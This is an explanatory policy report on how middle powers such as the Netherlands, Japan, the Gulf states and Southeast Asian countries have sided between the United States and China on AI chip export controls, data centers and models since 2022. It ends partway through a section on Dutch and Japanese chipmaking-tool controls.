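# How middle powers have sided on AI chip controls, data centers and models since 2022

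## The chips, the rules and the choices countries faced

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make those chips. Most of the world's advanced chip factories, and some of the most important machine builders, are outside the United States, so the restrictions could work only if other countries cooperated. The United States pressed those countries to help. China applied its own pressure by limiting mineral exports, and it had technology of its own to offer. Analysts often call the countries in between middle powers. Used loosely, the term covers any state other than the United States and China with enough money, technology, energy, territory or market size to affect the AI supply chain, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore as well as Japan and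 India.

### From minerals to models

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells most of them, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese maker. The supply chain begins with minerals, and China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths. Exporters of several of these need the Chinese government's permission, which gives China leverage in negotiations. In July 2025 the United States dropped its license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

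A chip factory lays thin films on a silicon wafer, prints patterns on them with light, and etches away unneeded material, over hundreds of steps. The printing, called lithography, is the hardest part. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which makers of the most advanced chips rely on. It shares the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon. DUV machines still matter because a factory can print finer patterns with them by making several passes. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other chipmaking equipment.

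Designing an AI chip and making one are separate businesses. American firms lead in design, though Huawei also sells AI chips of its own design. *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*, a 2025 column from the Council on Foreign Relations, went further and called the American position a monopoly, the only one the United States held among the inputs to AI. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan. They also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory.

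Thousands of finished chips then go into a data center. A country needs electricity, land, money and permits to host one, but not a chip industry. CFR points out that the Gulf states have plenty of energy and capital, while builders in the United States wait for permits and grid connections. The owner of a data center can rent out its computing power over the internet, so a Chinese company can train a model on American chips in Southeast Asia without the chips entering China.

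The last step is the model, and American and Chinese companies build most of the leading ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files and run them on their own machines, and governments can do little to stop this.

Middle powers hold different positions along this chain. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make products that neither the United States nor China can quickly replace, and Washington wants them to stop selling some of these products to China. The Gulf and Southeast Asian states mostly want Washington to let them buy chips.

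### The American rules, 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, writes the rules. On October 7, 2022, it required licenses for sending China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain tools for making advanced chips. It also limited how Americans could help produce advanced chips in China. BIS cited concerns about weapons design, military modernization and mass surveillance.

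Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which had much the same processors as the restricted chips but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced its limit on link speed with limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance for its size, which brought both chips under the controls. It also restricted more chipmaking tools. To stop resale to China, the department extended the license requirement for AI chips to three groups of countries that include the Gulf states, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. This change mattered most to middle powers because it gave governments with no chip industry a stake in American export law.

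The Commerce Department issued another round of controls in December 2024. The new controls covered 24 types of chipmaking tools, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. The department also added 140 Chinese entities to its blacklist, the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service notes that the memory controls affected South Korean firms operating in China.

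Analysts disagree about whether the controls have slowed China much. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that the controls have made limited progress toward their goals and have clearly boosted China's drive for self-reliance. A government deciding whether to join had to consider that it might give up sales for a small effect.

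### How American law reaches a Dutch or Japanese machine

Export controls usually cover goods leaving the country that imposes them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreigners make abroad, if the goods rely on American technology. The Commerce Department used the rule in 2020 against foreign factories that made chips for Huawei, and in 2022 extended it to AI chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024.

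1. The machine contains electronics, and so at least one chip.
2. Some factory, perhaps in Taiwan, made that chip. The factory's equipment very probably included an important tool that is American, or that another company built with American technology or software. American tools are so common in chip factories that BIS presumes this of any chip at all.
3. The chip therefore counts as a product of American technology, and a machine with that chip inside can fall under American jurisdiction even if no American had a hand in building it.
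4. Jurisdiction alone blocks nothing. The machine must also be of a listed type, and the seller must know, or have reason to know, that it is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo, or that one of certain blacklisted chip companies has a part in the deal.
5. The seller then needs a license from Washington, unless an exemption applies.

Foreign companies follow the rules mostly because they need American parts, software and customers, and the Commerce Department can cut them off from all three.

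The exemption is where governments come in. Broadly, a seller needs no American license if it exports from a country on a list that the Commerce Department drew up, or from a country with equivalent controls of its own, provided that the seller does not belong to a Chinese parent. A government with equivalent controls thus keeps the licensing of its own companies in its own hands. Without them, and without a place on the list, it leaves the decision to Washington. On the day after the rule appeared, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memo, expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce related controls within weeks, in exchange for their exemptions. (The MATCH Act, the subject of FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), is a bill that would give allies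 150 days to make the same choice.)

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration took chip controls much further. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, and a buyer's chances of getting one depended on its location and where its parent company was headquartered. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025) described a shift from a simple line around China to a system that governed who could import chips, how many, where they could go and under what security. Commentators grouped countries into three tiers under the rule.

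| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | Exempt from licensing, after the buyer signs a certificate |
| Middle | About 150 countries, among them India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Approval likely up to a national cap, refusal beyond it |
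| Third | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Refusal likely |

The rule's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s per country. That would have been ample for Estonia but was far below demand in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund agreed in May 2025 to acquire several hundred thousand advanced chips, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations.

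Countries could get more chips than the cap initially allowed. A government could have its cap raised, to double at most, by giving Washington security assurances. Each buyer could also import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Chips for data-center operators that the United States had vetted counted against the operator's allowance, not the country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies from the first tier could apply for a single approval covering many countries, whereas an Indian or Emirati company needed a separate one for each. The easiest way for a middle-tier country to get a lot of computing power was therefore probably to let an American cloud company build it.

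The tiers split the European Union, with ten members in the first tier and the other seventeen outside it. CFR describes many middle-tier governments, especially those in the Gulf, as furious. American chip and cloud companies also objected, warning that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, noted that the Commerce Department promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain. It is hard to tell how much the foreign protests influenced the decision, because Nvidia also wanted the rule withdrawn and the president was about to announce large chip deals in the Gulf that it would have obstructed.

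The rule then went unenforced for eighteen months. On November 19, 2026, the department formally removed most of it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The same measure restored the license requirement for the country groups of 2023 and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to those five countries would end up elsewhere. Exporters now also need a license for chips bound for any data center that they know will rent substantial computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS (2026) says this requirement is meant to stop companies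 from getting around the existing restrictions through remote access.

American policy toward China itself changed about as much. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published in April 2026 by the London institute Chatham House, objected that the president had relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chip while Congress was pushing to tighten them, and that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could not plan around such swings. Later that year the administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. American Action Forum reads this as a sign that export controls are spreading from hardware to AI systems.

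### Five separate choices

A state sides with one of the two powers when it chooses that power on a specific issue. Governments faced five such issues between 2022 and 2026, and a government's choice on one did not determine its choices on the others.

Only countries whose companies make something China needs can match American export controls. Doing so reduces those companies' sales and invites retaliation from Beijing.

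A country that hosts data centers has to decide whose chips go inside and who runs them. Suppliers attach conditions to these choices. Before Microsoft invested in G42, an AI company in the UAE, in 2024, the US government made G42 get rid of its Chinese hardware, according to CFR. The US has also expanded its offer into a single package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, under the program in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). A government that accepts the package for the data center may therefore be choosing its models as well.

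Policing diversion means stopping people from illegally sending restricted chips through the country to China. It requires customs checks, company registers and prosecutions, and it may drive away business. Chatham House mentions allegations that smugglers used Malaysia and Singapore in this way. A government can side with China on this issue by not looking hard for smuggling, which makes its choice difficult to observe.

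Governments have little control over which AI models are adopted in their countries. Companies, universities and individual programmers choose models that are cheap and work, so a million downloads of a Chinese model may have nothing to do with foreign policy. A ministry that builds a national system on a Chinese model has made a more deliberate choice.

Finally, a state can join Pax Silica, the American-led AI supply chain coalition formed in December 2025, or the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative. A state gives up little by signing unless membership brings obligations.

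### Hedging, neutrality and indecision

Hedging means keeping useful ties with both powers, despite the drawbacks, so as not to depend on either. Those drawbacks make hedging recognizable. For example, a government might fill its main data center with American chips and also pay for a smaller Huawei system, which is slower and annoys Washington. The second system makes little sense as a purchase of computing power, but it may make a lot of sense as insurance against an American cutoff.

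A neutral government declines to help either side against the other and tries to treat them alike, which it can do with hardly any ties to either. A hedging government can favor one side, and even align closely with Washington on chips, as long as it keeps a working alternative.

Indecision is easy to mistake for hedging, because an undecided government also has ties with both powers. But it did not plan those ties or make sacrifices to keep them, and it tends to give them up at the first firm demand. A government that refuses a demand and accepts the penalty is probably hedging, while one that has not yet replied may have no policy.

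Chatham House recommends that middle powers spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states because American policy is unpredictable. A country that did this would depend less on the United States without moving closer to China. The motive is the same as in hedging, but the protection comes from third countries.

### Telling pressure from interest

A government that restricts sales to China a month after an American delegation visits may have given in to pressure, or it may have wanted the restriction all along and been glad not to act alone. Ministers' own accounts do not settle which, because they seldom admit to giving in. Both explanations can apply to one policy, if a government wanted some controls but accepted their breadth only because Washington insisted. The same problem arises when China applies pressure through mineral licenses, as the United States does through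 chip licenses.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. A policy that follows a demand within days, or arrives just before a threatened rule takes effect, suggests pressure, while a draft or parliamentary debate from before the demand suggests the country was acting in its own interest. But it is easy to read too much into timing. In December 2024, the American exemptions and the expected Japanese and Dutch controls came as a pair, which is consistent with either a threat or a bargain that all three governments wanted.

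A threat on record, such as a bill with a deadline, a tariff letter or a license that officials hold back until they get an answer, is better evidence of pressure. The lack of a recorded threat proves little, since diplomats make threats in private. A country that refuses to give in to a threat ends up worse off than if nobody had asked, while turning down an offer leaves it where it was. Chip licenses make the two hard to tell apart. If Washington restricts a country's chip supply and then proposes to lift the restriction on conditions, the proposal looks like an offer, but Washington created the shortage. It is fairer to compare the proposal with what the country could buy before the restriction. The Gulf states could buy AI chips without a license until October 2023, so by that standard the American offers they received later were partly pressure.

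When a government gives up revenue or risks retaliation and gets nothing it values in return, that suggests it acted under pressure. But governments also accept losses and risks for their own security, so the test is whether a government accepted more than its own aims required, for instance by banning equipment that its security services had seen no reason to ban.

The strongest evidence of whether a government adopted a policy under American pressure or in its own interest is what happens after the pressure lifts. A policy adopted only to satisfy Washington should then weaken. The United States has unintentionally created some tests of this by changing course, as when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. But a policy can outlast the pressure even if it doesn't serve the country's interest. Ministries keep rules out of habit, companies that have already paid for compliance stop complaining,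 and a government may expect Washington to renew its demand, as it did for five countries in November 2026. A quick reversal is therefore stronger evidence that a policy came from pressure than survival is that the policy served the country's interest.

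## Four readings of how these countries have chosen

Officials and analysts interpret middle powers' choices since 2022 in four main ways. American officials and supporters of tighter allied controls believe that these countries will have to choose a side, and that most will choose the United States. Others think the rivalry has given these countries more bargaining power. Researchers at several think tanks respond that this power is limited, because a country that buys from both sides still cannot make what it buys. The Chinese government describes the contest as American coercion and says that China offers open technology and an equal voice. These readings overlap, and analysts sometimes use the same country as evidence for different ones, as with the UAE, which appears in three.

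### Countries must choose, and most will choose Washington

American companies design the best AI chips and build the most capable models, and the US government can decide which foreigners may have them. It has reason to be selective, because technology that goes to a country with close Chinese ties may end up helping China. A government that wants the best systems therefore has to earn Washington's trust by giving up some of what it does with China. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes a State Department statement that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they take a substantial part in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI).

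Washington has not held this line consistently. In May 2025 Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* already described an American demand for an urgent, binary choice. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said he had no interest in a "purity test" and that the United States would soon run out of friends if it applied one. The American tone hardened after China launched WAICO in July with 29 founding members, so the harder line may reflect worry as much as confidence.

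The MATCH Act applies the same reasoning to exporters through its 150-day deadline for allies. The deadline makes sense only if its backers expect the Netherlands and Japan to value American parts and customers more than their sales to China.

Siding with Washington can also be in a country's own interest. Chan and Tang cite two Carnegie Endowment researchers, Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy, who think it may be vital for Britain and Germany, because neither has a frontier model of its own and both need American chips and data-center investment. Gulf states may want American military protection. In Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies", because Washington has a reason to defend a region full of American-linked data centers. Semafor considers this untested, and says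 recent American security promises to Qatar and Saudi Arabia arguably owed more to old-fashioned lobbying than to investment. For Washington, one aim of the Gulf deals is to tie the region's digital infrastructure to American technology instead of Chinese alternatives, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American lead in frontier AI as a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how the technology spreads. That would explain the urgency, but it also gives a patient government a reason to wait.

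If this reading is right, allies should have matched American controls once refusing had serious consequences, data-center hosts should have removed Chinese equipment in return for chips, and countries that joined both organizations should have left one. The effect should be weakest where Washington controls little, as with open-weight models.

### Rivalry gives "swing countries" bargaining power

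Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow whom Chan and Tang interviewed, says Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a powerful network of allies. This gives leverage to what he calls "swing countries", which could side with either one.

Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now affiliated with Harvard, says that "everyone is hedging". Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. It has signed a data-center deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, and local officials report that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. A country can therefore do business with both powers, but these figures are not evidence that joining both organizations brings in more business, because the record Chinese investment came before Kazakhstan joined either one. Masalimova considers the country's position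 "very precarious".

Many in Southeast Asia want the same freedom. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, says Indonesia should be able to belong to both groups and choose the best system. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, admits that being caught in the middle is uncomfortable, but thinks it is safer for the region than being known for siding with one power against the other. Wong and colleagues believe Southeast Asian countries can draw on both suppliers to a surprising degree, provided they build up their own capabilities. That is demanding, and a country without engineers has less to bargain with. Malaysia, for example, needs 50,000 engineers but produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year.

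Mulani and Fort find in *AI oases* that two Gulf states, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have unusual advantages in capital, energy and centralized government, and that their investments are reshaping the supply chain. Neither can compete with American or Chinese chip designers and model builders, so both try to become indispensable as investors and hosts. But Mulani and Fort wrote the paper as advice to the US government, and they describe both states as moving toward Washington. Their evidence is of countries that got good terms for siding with the United States, rather than for staying between it and China.

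*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a fuller theory of where the bargaining power comes from. It starts from the fact that nobody, including the developers, can fully explain why a large AI model produces a particular answer. The United States and China therefore cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. Governments rely instead on certificates, audits and disclosure rules, and authority passes to whoever runs institutions that others trust. Tran thinks this favors "technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on anyone.

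Tran tests the idea by comparing South Korea, Singapore and India, tracing how each government acted. Network theory supplies the vocabulary, though Tran does not measure any networks. Each country illustrates one mechanism:

- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, while it depends on the United States for its security, so a firm commitment to either would be costly and hard to reverse. When American controls threatened the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, Seoul obtained waivers that let the companies keep bringing in American equipment. Tran compares the waivers to options, because they bought time before the companies had to make multibillion-dollar decisions about their supply chains.
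- Singapore practices what Tran calls selective alignment, working with different partners on separate tasks. Its strengths are data centers, undersea cables and well-regarded rules, and it can change partners more easily than a country full of chip factories can. Industry groups have adopted its 2019 framework for governing AI as a template.
- India tries to change what the argument is about, which Tran calls normative intermediation. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and precaution and toward development and inclusion, and later negotiations kept some of that language.

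The Singaporean and Indian cases concern influence over standards and wording, and neither shows a country getting more chips, or easier terms for them, by acting as a broker. The Korean waivers come closer to showing such a benefit, but Tran concedes that they were fragile, since Washington signaled in mid-2025 that it might revoke them. Tran also lists South Korea's first-tier place under the AI Diffusion Rule as part of Seoul's response to that threat, but Washington had assigned the place months before the threat and had already announced the rule's withdrawal. The choice of cases is also a problem, because Tran looks at three capable countries and at none that tried to act as a broker and failed. Tran does not claim that the governments planned these strategies or that the study establishes a full causal theory, so it remains unclear how much the bargaining position helped them.

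On this reading, a country that both powers are courting should get better terms than a country with similar assets that has committed to one side. Each power should improve its offers after the other makes a move, and should rarely penalize the country for dealing with both.

### Hedging leaves a country dependent

A country can bargain well and still depend on what it bargained for. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) distinguishes dependence, which it considers unavoidable, from subordination, in which a country stays formally sovereign but loses practical control over the systems its defense, health care and industry run on. A second supplier offers little protection if it cannot replace what the first withholds.

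Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and some datasets, but keep control of how they use the results. Europe, Japan and South Korea would begin with AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the product than about its price. Much of the money would come from public purchasing. EU public bodies spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works, while the EU's latest tender for large AI computing centers offers up to 10 billion euros in public funds. Binding orders would give companies revenue to borrow against, as launch orders did for Airbus.

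Brookings acknowledges that the difficulties are large. The effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can supply tens of billions. Washington might retaliate through chip licenses or trade measures. Noetra, the Japanese robotics-model project that Brookings would build the first joint effort around, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the coalition would depend on American permission from the start.

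Others who worry about dependence disagree about the remedy. Anton Leicht, the Carnegie researcher, wants allied democracies to build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers AI independence unattainable and prefers trusted partnerships built on complementary strengths. Leicht has also come to see promise in Europe's industrial data and expertise, which lack only a frontier model. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that integrating European industry with American labs would let those labs capture more of it. They disagree about whether closer ties would give Europe leverage over the Americans or the reverse, which probably depends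 on which side could more easily do without the other.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argue that the right strategy depends on how AI develops, especially on how fast the best systems improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between those systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. If Korean hospitals could do nearly everything with a free model that they can do with the best American one, the premium would be small and losing American access would do them little harm. If only the best model could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did, the premium would be large and Washington would have a lot of leverage.

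The four scenarios combine fast or slow progress with a large or small gap between the best models and cheap ones. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. More computing power keeps producing better models, leading labs stop competitors from training cheap models on their outputs, and American chip controls help to hold China back. Washington then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems from most foreigners, as it briefly did in June 2026. Judging by their names, "Tiered Access" combines slower progress with a large gap, "Transform or Die" fast progress with a small gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small gap.

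Winter-Levy and his coauthors conclude that a hold on some chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the ones that are worst for middle powers. The Netherlands and Japan have such a hold through their chipmaking tools. But when they use it to restrict China, they help preserve the American lead, and so help bring about the world in which they most need Washington's goodwill.

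Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sorts the available strategies into four types. It argues that each can give a country some say over its AI, but not full control.

| Strategy | What a country does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize | Makes itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, through ASML; Taiwan, through the chipmaker TSMC | Choosing the wrong niche, or losing the company to a foreign buyer, as Britain lost DeepMind to Google in 2014 |
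| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | The UAE, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-center project | Little room to maneuver if the superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, computing power and rules with other countries | The European Union | Difficult coordination among members that still rely on American cloud companies |
| Hedge | Combines technology from several countries with its own | Japan, Singapore | High costs, and suspicion from the suppliers |

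Chatham House recommends alignment mainly for states with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties to one superpower. It advises them to put the terms in writing and to keep enough expertise at home to leave if those terms get worse. It thinks the UAE made a good bargain because the country had capital and energy to offer. Hedging suits richer countries that can afford to make incompatible systems work together.

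"Hedging" here covers more than keeping useful ties with both powers. In Chatham House's account, Japan combines Nvidia chips, American cloud services and American frontier models with domestic telecommunications firms and Japanese-language models. None of these is Chinese. Japan has made itself somewhat less dependent on the United States, but it has no Chinese alternative to threaten Washington with. Its example therefore provides little evidence about whether playing the two powers against each other works.

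If hedging hides dependence, countries with two suppliers should be nearly as vulnerable to an American cutoff as countries with one. Countries that make something irreplaceable should also get better treatment than those that only have other options.

### Beijing's reading: American coercion, Chinese openness

The Chinese government says the United States is restricting China's access to advanced chips and machinery in pursuit of a monopoly on AI. Its embassy in Washington said in a statement reported by Chan and Tang that the two powers should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that AI "should not be owned by major countries". Beijing promotes WAICO as open and inclusive, and as a champion of emerging economies.

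The best argument for this view is that nobody can take back an open-weight Chinese model once a country has downloaded it, and the model costs little or nothing to obtain. A country that relies on American chips needs licenses that Washington can refuse, and one that uses an American model over the internet can suddenly lose access.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), critics of Beijing at the American Enterprise Institute, acknowledge in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China has also gained diplomatic ground in developing countries while Washington kept away from multilateral bodies. Between 2023 and 2025 China proposed a global governance initiative, a capacity-building plan and a global action plan. Chinese companies have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. A government with few regulators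 and a small budget can get equipment, models, training and advice on rules from China in one package. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, has found Chinese official grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients, so this is better evidence of China's appeal to poorer countries than to the Netherlands or the UAE.

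Wong and Fedasiuk doubt that the package comes without conditions. Chinese rules require developers to screen training data for politically sensitive material, and the effects remain in a model even after a user removes its basic filters. They also worry that a country that buys Chinese equipment and takes Chinese advice will copy Chinese regulation for convenience, which would make it harder for American companies to compete there. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the long-term winners of technological revolutions are those who pioneer the standards, and that China understands this.

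A more direct problem is that China also restricts exports, through its mineral licenses. Models already released stay available, but future ones may not be released. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced Chinese AI, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*.

If Beijing's reading is right, American allies imposed controls after American threats and would loosen them once the threats weakened. Countries that are free to choose would adopt Chinese technology, and China would rarely punish countries that side with Washington.

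### Where the readings part

The Dutch and Japanese controls are Beijing's best example of American coercion, and Beijing would lose that example if the controls turned out to serve the two countries' own interests. American officials do not need the controls to have been voluntary, since a government that gives in to pressure has still sided with Washington. But whether the two governments acted under pressure or in their own interests affects how long the controls will last.

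Chinese retaliation bears on all four readings. If China's mineral restrictions have made governments drop their controls, Washington is not the only power that can force a choice. Tran thinks such pressure could backfire by speeding up South Korea's compliance with American rules. Whether or not it works, punishing trading partners is hard to reconcile with Beijing's account, in which China offers equal partnership.

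It is harder to tell what countries have gained by hedging, because those that hedge often have other attractions. Investors might have come to Kazakhstan for its minerals and cheap electricity, or to the Gulf for its capital, whatever those governments did about China. The useful comparison is between the terms a hedging country got and those of a similar country that committed to one side early, or between the same country's terms before and after it gave up one of its partners.

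Whether American chips and models have substitutes depends on the frontier premium, which may differ between the two. Brookings describes Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier, which implies a small premium for models. If that lasts, Washington will have little leverage from models, but its leverage from chips could remain strong because downloaded models still need chips to run.

That also bears on whether using a model commits a country to anything. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, thinks policy can separate hardware supply chains but software crosses borders too easily for a clean break. Saudi Arabia's choices seem to support this. The kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, while Humain, a Saudi AI company, launched a platform on a Chinese open model in September 2026. If Wong and Fedasiuk are right, the commitment comes later, through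 standards and habits, and won't be visible in download counts.

The sharpest disagreement is over double membership. Indonesia's Pangestu thinks a country should be able to join both organizations, but the State Department has drafted a letter to partners that would rule this out. Kazakhstan has already joined both, so Washington will have to act on its warning, drop it, or keep Kazakhstan as a member while excluding it from valuable deals. Outsiders could hardly see that last penalty.

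## Did the Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking tools under American pressure?

The Netherlands and Japan both restricted exports of their chipmaking tools after Washington asked them to, so American pressure clearly played a part. But both kept their rules narrower than the American ones for years, and neither has dropped them, although Washington has hardly changed its own rules on tools since December 2024. American pressure probably explains when the two governments acted, while their own security worries and commercial interests explain how far they went. Since April 2026, Congress has also been trying to determine how far their restrictions go, and the Dutch government has opposed that effort much more strongly than it opposed the American requests of 2023.

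### The Dutch controls, 2019 to 2025

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to send an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale for months. The license expired in mid-2019, around the time Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, and the government did not renew it. Blocking the sale required no new law, because EUV machines were already on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries license exports of goods with military uses. The group decides by consensus and includes Russia, so individual countries had to make any later additions aimed at China themselves.

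The Netherlands took longer to restrict DUV machines. A month after the American rules of October 2022, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would not copy them one for one. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding in Washington. Schreinemacher announced new controls that March in a letter to parliament that did not name China or ASML, and the controls took effect in September. They cover some tools for depositing thin films and ASML's newer immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

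| Date | What the Dutch government did | What Washington had done first |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Let the license for an EUV machine lapse | Lobbied against the sale |
| September 2023 | Required licenses for newer immersion machines (NXT:2000i and later) and some deposition tools | Issued its own rules in October 2022, then held talks with the Dutch and Japanese |
| January 2024 | Withdrew part of a license for two of those models, affecting a few Chinese customers | Asked for some shipments to stop, according to press reports |
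| September 2024 | Required licenses for older immersion machines (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Claimed authority over the same machines in October 2023, when they were going to certain advanced Chinese factories |
| April 2025 | Required licenses for some measuring and inspection equipment | Issued its December 2024 package |

The United States acted first every time, which suggests pressure, but the Dutch licensing requirement of September 2024 complicates that reading. ASML already needed an American license to send the older immersion machines to some Chinese factories. Under the new requirement, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead. The government thus regained a decision that Washington had taken over, but it had to control the machines itself to do so. American pressure can therefore lead to a Dutch control even when the Dutch government mainly wants to keep Washington out of the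 decision.

The Dutch government has always given national security as its reason for controlling chipmaking tools. In an answer recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the cabinet described the controls as neutral between countries, proportionate and designed to disturb the market as little as possible. These statements are weak evidence of motive, because European Union law lets a member state control goods outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The cabinet would therefore have needed a security argument even if it had acted only to please Washington.

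### Japan's 23 types of equipment

Japan's trade ministry announced its controls in March 2023, and they took effect on July 23. They cover 23 types of equipment, 11 for depositing films on wafers and the rest for cleaning, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The list is broader than the Dutch one because Japan's industry is broader. Nikon makes lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron, the country's largest toolmaker, sells equipment for deposition, etching and cleaning.

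Japan's rules, like the Dutch ones, do not name China. Exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories, but need individual approval for everywhere else, including China. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan had no particular country in mind. Leaving China unnamed made it harder for Beijing to call the measure hostile and let the ministry approve sales to China case by case without changing the rule.

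### What the two countries still allow

The American rules restrict types of machine, as the Dutch and Japanese rules do, but they also restrict what anyone may send to a factory that makes advanced chips, whatever type of machine it is, and what Americans may do there. The stated American policy is to refuse many sales. The Dutch and Japanese rules mainly require a license for listed equipment, and officials can grant one. A Chinese factory that makes ordinary chips may therefore still be able to buy an older immersion machine from ASML, and DUV machines without immersion need no Dutch license.

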